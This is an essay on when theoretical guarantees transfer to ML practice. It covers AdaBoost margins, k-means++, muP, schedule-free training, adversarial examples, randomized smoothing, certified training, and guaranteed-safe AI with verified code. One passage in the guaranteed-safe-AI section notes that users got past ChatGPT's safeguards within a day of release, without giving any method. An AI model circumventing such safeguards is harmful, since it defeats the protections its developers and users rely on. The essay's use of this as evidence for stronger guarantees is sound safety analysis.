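AdaBoost's guarantee transfers to practice unusually well because its only condition concerns a quantity that the program measures in every round, the error ε of the current rule. Users of gradient descent, by contrast, can't look up the constant L that its guarantee depends on. Freund and Schapire's earlier methods needed to know in advance how much better than chance the rules would be, but AdaBoost adapts to their actual accuracy. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost to build a fast face detector, and similar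 detectors ended up in many digital cameras.

The condition can fail when some labels are wrong. AdaBoost keeps raising the weight of examples it can't fit. At ε = 0.4, the weight of an example that every rule gets wrong grows by 25 per cent per round, or by a factor of 87 in 20 rounds. Eventually mislabelled examples dominate the weighted set, and the learner can't beat chance on it. In experiments that Thomas Dietterich published in 2000, AdaBoost did much worse on very noisy labels than bagging, which averages rules trained on random resamples.

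### The argument about margins

The training error bound doesn't explain why AdaBoost does well on new examples. Freund and Schapire's first bound on test error grew with the number of rounds, which implied that long runs would overfit, but they often didn't. On a dataset of printed letters, AdaBoost with decision trees fitted every training example after five rounds, yet its error on new letters fell from 8.4 per cent at that point to 3.1 per cent after 1,000 rounds.

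In 1998 Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee used margins to explain why boosting's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. The margin of an example is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one, so an 80–20 vote has a margin of 0.6. More rounds can raise the margins even when the training error is already zero. They proved that the test error is, with high probability, at most the share of training examples with a margin below any chosen θ, plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the complexity of a single rule and shrinks as θ and the number of examples grow, but it doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

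Leo Breiman tested the idea that margins explain AdaBoost's results by designing an algorithm around it. His algorithm, arc-gv, provably reaches the largest possible value of the smallest margin. When both algorithms used decision trees with the same number of leaves, arc-gv had better margins than AdaBoost but a worse test error, which should not have happened if the idea were right.

In 2006, Lev Reyzin and Schapire repeated Breiman's experiment and found that arc-gv had chosen deeper trees. A tree with 16 leaves can be 4 to 15 questions deep, so giving the trees equal numbers of leaves hadn't made them equally complex. They also ran both algorithms with single-question rules, for which depth can't vary. Arc-gv still had the larger smallest margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most of the other examples and a lower test error. This fits the 1998 theorem, which depends on the whole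 distribution of margins.

Margin theory survived as an explanation of why AdaBoost resists overfitting, but it did not produce a better algorithm, at least in the simple form of maximising the smallest margin. People still use AdaBoost, which was derived from a bound on training error.

### k-means++

The k-means problem is to place k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre. The usual heuristic, Lloyd's method, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It is a form of alternating minimisation, and badly chosen starting centres can leave it stuck at a poor solution.

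Suppose k-means is used to split four points, at the corners of a rectangle 100 wide and 1 high, into two clusters. The best solution puts one centre midway between the two points on each short side, with a cost of 1. If k-means starts from two of the points chosen at random, there is a one in three chance that both are on the same short side. In that case it groups the top two points together and the bottom two together, moves the centres to the middle of the long sides, and stops there with a cost of 10,000.

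In 2007, David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii proposed a different way to start, called k-means++. It picks the first centre at random from the data and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. In the rectangle, if the first centre is a corner on the left, the squared distances of the other corners are 1, 10,000 and 10,001, so the chance of the bad start falls from one in three to about one in 20,000.

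Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the starting centers chosen by k-means++ have an expected cost at most 8(ln k + 2) times the best possible, before Lloyd's method improves them. The theorem assumes only that cost is measured in squared distances, so it holds wherever people use the method. With ten clusters the factor is about 34, too loose to predict the actual cost. But the bound rules out the unlimited failure possible with a uniformly random start. With two clusters and four points at the corners of a rectangle, for example, a random start can leave Lloyd's method stuck at a cost that grows without limit, relative to the best one, as the rectangle gets wider. In Arthur and Vassilvitskii's experiments, k-means++ usually led to lower costs than a random start, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and Lloyd's method finished sooner.

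This is close to what Langford described, an algorithm that theory makes roughly right and more automatic. The widely used Python library scikit-learn goes a step beyond the theorem by drawing several candidates for each new centre and keeping the best. This greedy version tends to work better, but theorists have since shown that its worst case is worse than the original's.

### μP

Hyperparameters tuned on a small network often don't suit a large one. Yang's maximal update parameterisation (μP) addresses this problem for networks that differ in width, the number n of units in each layer.

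A rough calculation shows where the rule comes from. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so most of their contributions cancel and the total is about 1 at any width. Each Adam update moves every weight by about the step size α. For a given example, these moves can all push the total in the same direction, changing it by about αn. With α = 0.001, that change is 1 at a width of 1,000 and 10 at a width of 10,000. A step size that suits the smaller network is therefore too large for the larger one, and making α proportional to 1/n corrects this. Similar arguments for the other layers give the following rules for Adam.

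| Layer | Typical size of the starting weights | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Same at every width | Same at every width |
| Hidden | Proportional to 1/√n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |

The usual set-up has a single step size for all layers and larger starting weights in the output layer.

Yang's theorems concern what happens as n goes to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues, every choice of exponents that lets the network train without blowing up leads to one of two kinds of limit. In one, the hidden features stay at their random starting values and the network only learns to combine them. In the other, which μP achieves, the features change throughout training. The first limit is easier to analyse, and theorists proved a good deal about it, even though the network doesn't learn features in it.

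The theory predicts that under μP the best step size stays the same as the network gets wider. In experiments with transformers on a collection of Wikipedia text, the best step size stayed nearly constant under μP and fell with width under the usual scaling. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the final run. The comparison doesn't show how close the settings were to the best ones, because GPT-3's settings may have been poor and a full search on the large model would take too much computation. Cerebras later used μP for the larger models in its Cerebras-GPT family.

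Yang and colleagues found that regularisation settings, such as weight decay, don't transfer, and other researchers had to work out separate rules for depth. The theory also assumes infinite width, but the width of a real network is far smaller than the size of its dataset. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well. The best settings seem to stabilise quickly as width grows, and there is some evidence on why, but no proof for networks of realistic size.

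The critic on LessWrong was right that a simple model is enough to find the rule, as the calculation above shows. But theorists derived the scaling before it was folklore among practitioners, and a simple argument is easier to find once the answer is known. The batch size rules have a more mixed history. Practitioners already used the linear rule for SGD, which raises the step size fourfold when the batch is four times larger, before theorists explained it by treating SGD as a continuous random process. The same kind of analysis then suggested a new rule for Adam, which raises the step size only twofold for the same increase in batch size.

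### Schedule-free training

Averaging the points a method visits is an old idea in the theory of SGD. Suppose a method minimises |w| from w = 1.05 with a constant step of 0.1. After ten steps it reaches 0.05, and from then on it jumps between 0.05 and −0.05. The average of all its points is 0.06 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 1,000. Averaging cancels the jumps without decaying the step size, and for convex functions it gives the best worst-case rate. Practitioners rarely used it for networks, because a plain average includes the bad early points and a decaying schedule gave much better models.

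Theorists later proved bounds for the last point of a run with a learning-rate schedule, and that point is the model people keep. The blog post *lr schedules* describes how to use one such bound, from papers by Aaron Defazio and colleagues in 2024 and Fabian Schaipp and colleagues in 2025, to calculate an upper bound on the loss from the step sizes and gradient norms. The theorem is about convex functions, but the curve it gives has the same shape as real loss curves, including the sudden drop when a warm-up–stable–decay schedule starts to decay.

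Defazio, who had shown with Bottou that SVRG fails in deep networks, and several colleagues also used the theory of averaging to remove the schedule. Their method keeps two sets of parameters, z and x:

y = (1 − β)x + βz

z ← z − α∇f(y)

x ← the average of all z so far

The gradient comes from a random batch, as in SGD, and x is the final model. With β = 1, this is classical averaging, where the average does not affect the steps. With β = 0.9, a common setting, the method computes each gradient at a point pulled slightly towards the average. The theorem covers convex functions whose gradients have length at most G. If the starting point is a distance D from the minimum and α = D/(G√T), the expected loss after T steps is at most DG/√T above the minimum, for every β from 0 to 1.

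These assumptions fail for neural networks, as Tran and colleagues' measurements showed for convexity. The theorem also leaves open the main practical choices, β and the step size. Its bound is the same for every β, yet in the experiments the old averaging methods at both ends of the range did worse than the new one. Its step size depends on the length of the run, which a schedule-free method isn't supposed to need, and on D and G, which are unknown.

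So users still have to tune. The developers recommend a warm-up and a higher β for very long runs. They warn that the method may not beat a schedule unless the user re-tunes the step size and regularisation, and they suggest starting with step sizes 10 to 50 times larger than usual for SGD and up to 10 times larger for AdamW. The AdamW version won AlgoPerf's self-tuning track with settings its developers had chosen beforehand. That result shows that one set of values can work across several tasks, but the theorem played no part in choosing them.

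## When does a guarantee protect where tests mislead?

A test score is an average over the cases tried. It is good evidence about similar cases, but weak evidence when conditions change or when someone searches for failures. Researchers have studied such searches most closely in image classifiers.

In 2013 two groups independently showed that tiny changes to an input, often invisible to people, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Random changes of the same size rarely have the same effect.

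A linear classifier shows why random testing misses adversarial examples. Suppose its score is the sum of 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a 32 × 32 image, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The inputs range from 0 to 1, and we change each one by 8/255, or about 0.03. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.02. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 0.96. An attacker can get the right signs from the gradient, but a tester who tries random changes will almost never find them.

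### Defences that passed their own tests

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to each training image and trains on the results. Many other defences also did well in their inventors' tests. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues tested a set of published defences with stronger attacks, and most of the defences failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites this study among several that broke earlier defences. Many attacks follow the network's gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless, even though the harmful changes still exist.

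A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly both as given and after every allowed change. Its accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more failures. RobustBench, a public ranking, makes this limit more reliable by running the same set of strong attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry and accepting results from better attacks.

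Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy because it counts only the images that the classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that no change below a stated size alters the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a linear classifier is easy to certify even if it is easy to fool. A certificate also proves only that the answer is stable, so a classifier that confidently calls a cat a dog can have a certificate for "dog".

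### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed a way to get certificates from any classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of every copy, and returns the class that the classifier picks most often. If the leading class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, no change shorter than

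R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 it is only 0.13. For scale, a change of length 1 could move one colour value by the full 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

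The proof is based on the worst case, the base classifier whose leading class would lose votes fastest as the image changes. When the image moves, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst classifier that gives the leading class 99 per cent of the votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the image. Moving the image 0.5, or one standard deviation, towards the boundary lowers the vote share to 91 per cent. After a move of 1.16, the image lies on the boundary and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

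The theorem assumes nothing about the network and, like AdaBoost's bound, depends only on quantities that the program can estimate as it runs. That is why it worked on ImageNet when other certificates did not scale that far. It certified 49 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. The larger radius needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 per cent.

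Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the guarantee is statistical. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the leading class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on that class's vote share, with a 0.1 per cent chance of error. The classifier abstains if the limit is below one half. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the limit is only 0.9993, which caps the radius at 0.80 for the paper's noise level of 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 0.95. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used 100,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and cleaned each copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. At 825 copies a second, one certificate takes about two minutes.

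Other certificates need only one run of the network. If a change of length d can never move the list of class scores by more than L·d, the answer can't change within a radius of

(best score − next-best score) / (L√2)

With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, the radius is 0.71. The easy way to bound L for an ordinary network is to multiply together the largest stretching factor of each layer. Ten layers with a factor of 3 each give L = 59,049 and a radius of about 0.00001, which is valid but too small to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances, and *LipNeXt* (2026) has scaled such designs to billions of parameters. Attention layers, which transformers are built on, have no finite L. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

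### The gap on CIFAR-10

In the standard test on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Smoothing is poorly suited to this test, because changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives a change of length 1.74, beyond the radius of 1.16 in the example.

The highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71 per cent, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first on RobustBench. Certified accuracy is about 32 percentage points lower. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reached 41.78 per cent by training on extra generated images, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, June 2026) reports 40.39 per cent as the best figure in its comparison.

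Loose proofs are only part of the reason. Melis and colleagues trained two networks with the same seven-layer design, one adversarially and the other so that a verifier could certify it.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Certified training | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the second network, the proofs cover nearly every image on which the attack fails, so a better verifier could add less than one point to the share of images certified. The guarantee comes with a loss of 20 points in accuracy on unaltered images. For the first network, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The 73.71 per cent network is also much larger than either.

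Someone who expects only known attacks should prefer the network with 73.71 per cent. A better attack could lower that figure, but no attack within the 8-level limit can lower a certified one. However, the limit is an imperfect stand-in for "a change that doesn't matter". *Adversarial Robustness Limits* found that people also misclassify many of the altered images that its best network gets wrong. A classifier that kept its original answer on those images would count as robust but disagree with human observers.

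### The paradox of certified training

Certified training needs a bound on how far the network's scores can move when the input changes. The simplest way to compute one is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and upper bound on every unit's value, layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and two units copy it. Their difference is always 0, but IBP keeps only the two ranges, so it bounds the difference between −2 and 2. Tighter methods also track how each unit depends on x.

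During training, the method adjusts the weights to improve the worst scores that the bounds allow. One would expect tighter bounds to give better networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on MNIST with several kinds of bound. They scored the tightness of each kind by how much it could certify on an ordinary network.

| Bound used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
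|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound gave the best network, which is consistent with the mathematics. If one bound is always tighter than another, as hBox is than IBP, it certifies every image that the other does, so its best possible weights are at least as good. But the theorem compares only the best possible weights, which gradient descent doesn't find.

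Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. Some, such as CROWN, can make the training loss jump after a tiny change in the weights, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. When a unit's input can be negative or positive, CROWN uses 0 as the lower bound on its output if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and the input itself otherwise. The lower bound is therefore 0 for a range from −1.01 to 1, but can be as low as −0.99 for a range from −0.99 to 1. Other bounds, such as DeepZ, are continuous but depend on the weights in a complicated way, which also makes the loss hard to minimise.

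The paradox still holds in 2026. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that IBP-based methods give the best results. The leading versions minimise

α · (loss from the IBP bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked images)

The interval bound propagation term is never below the worst-case loss and the attack term is never above it, so a mixture of the two can be higher or lower than that loss and guarantees nothing. The guarantee comes from a separate, much more exact verifier run after training, which is where exact methods are useful in this field, since they provide poor training signals.

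Certified training has had the same tuning problems as optimisers. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP and other older methods properly, those methods nearly matched newer ones at the 8-level limit, where progress has stalled. Earlier studies had often tuned their settings on the test images. Each certificate from those studies is still valid, but the share of new images that would get one is probably lower than reported.

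### Trusting a method with a weak bound

Critics online asked Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), about a learning method that works well but whose only proven bound is exponential. Christiano thought experiments were enough to settle the question, because developers would see whether the method was learning and nobody would be searching for cases where it fails. One critic worried that the method might meet a rare hard case, or that a change in conditions might make many tasks harder at once, and questioned whether developers would notice in time to pay for more training or switch to another method.

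The simplex method suggests when it is reasonable to rely on tests without a guarantee. A hard linear program makes the solver slow, so the user notices and can try an interior-point method. A fooled image classifier gives its wrong answer as quickly and confidently as a right one. A weak bound on speed is therefore a much smaller risk than a missing guarantee of correctness, unless someone can check the answers. Christiano's argument also left out the case where an opponent looks for failures, which is where the image defences broke down.

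### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone will not be enough for highly capable or safety-critical AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A long test record is also reliable only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a failure may still fail later if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Even if conditions do not change, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

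"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes building AI systems with three additional parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One objection is that the world model and the specification are the hard parts. Engineers already write both for aircraft controllers and for robots that must avoid collisions. Writing them for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require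 a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound depends only on ε and n, so a better verifier cannot make up for a worse model. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent requires an ε of about one in a million.

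They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That is plausible, but they also want a model that people can inspect, and the argument doesn't show that this is possible. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

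### Proofs about ordinary programs

In ordinary software, the world model and the specification are often much easier to write. The world model only has to describe how the programming language and processor behave, and many specifications are short. A proof about source code also depends on the compiler that translates it for the machine, but compilers can be proved correct too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a realistic C compiler verified with a proof assistant in 2005.

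Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle, and AI has made that much easier. In an early test, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the software company Galois found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own, with a person acting as project manager. Galois, which does this work commercially, reports in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can now automate the slowest and most difficult parts. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that proofs suit language models well because a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects wrong ones, so the model can keep trying and its mistakes do no harm.

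Making proofs of this kind easier to write does not make trained networks easy to verify. A proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, which a programmer can give for sorting, but nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat. Checking a network exactly is also slow, even with a better proof writer, because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of units. A proof that the software running an image classifier never misuses memory does not show that the classifier can tell a cat from a dog.

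Program proofs can still help when AI systems write code, because the proof is about the finished program, not the network that wrote it. This removes the need to trust the network, but someone still has to get the specification right, and Kleppmann expects that to become the difficult part. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a specification that requires only that a sorting program's output be in order.
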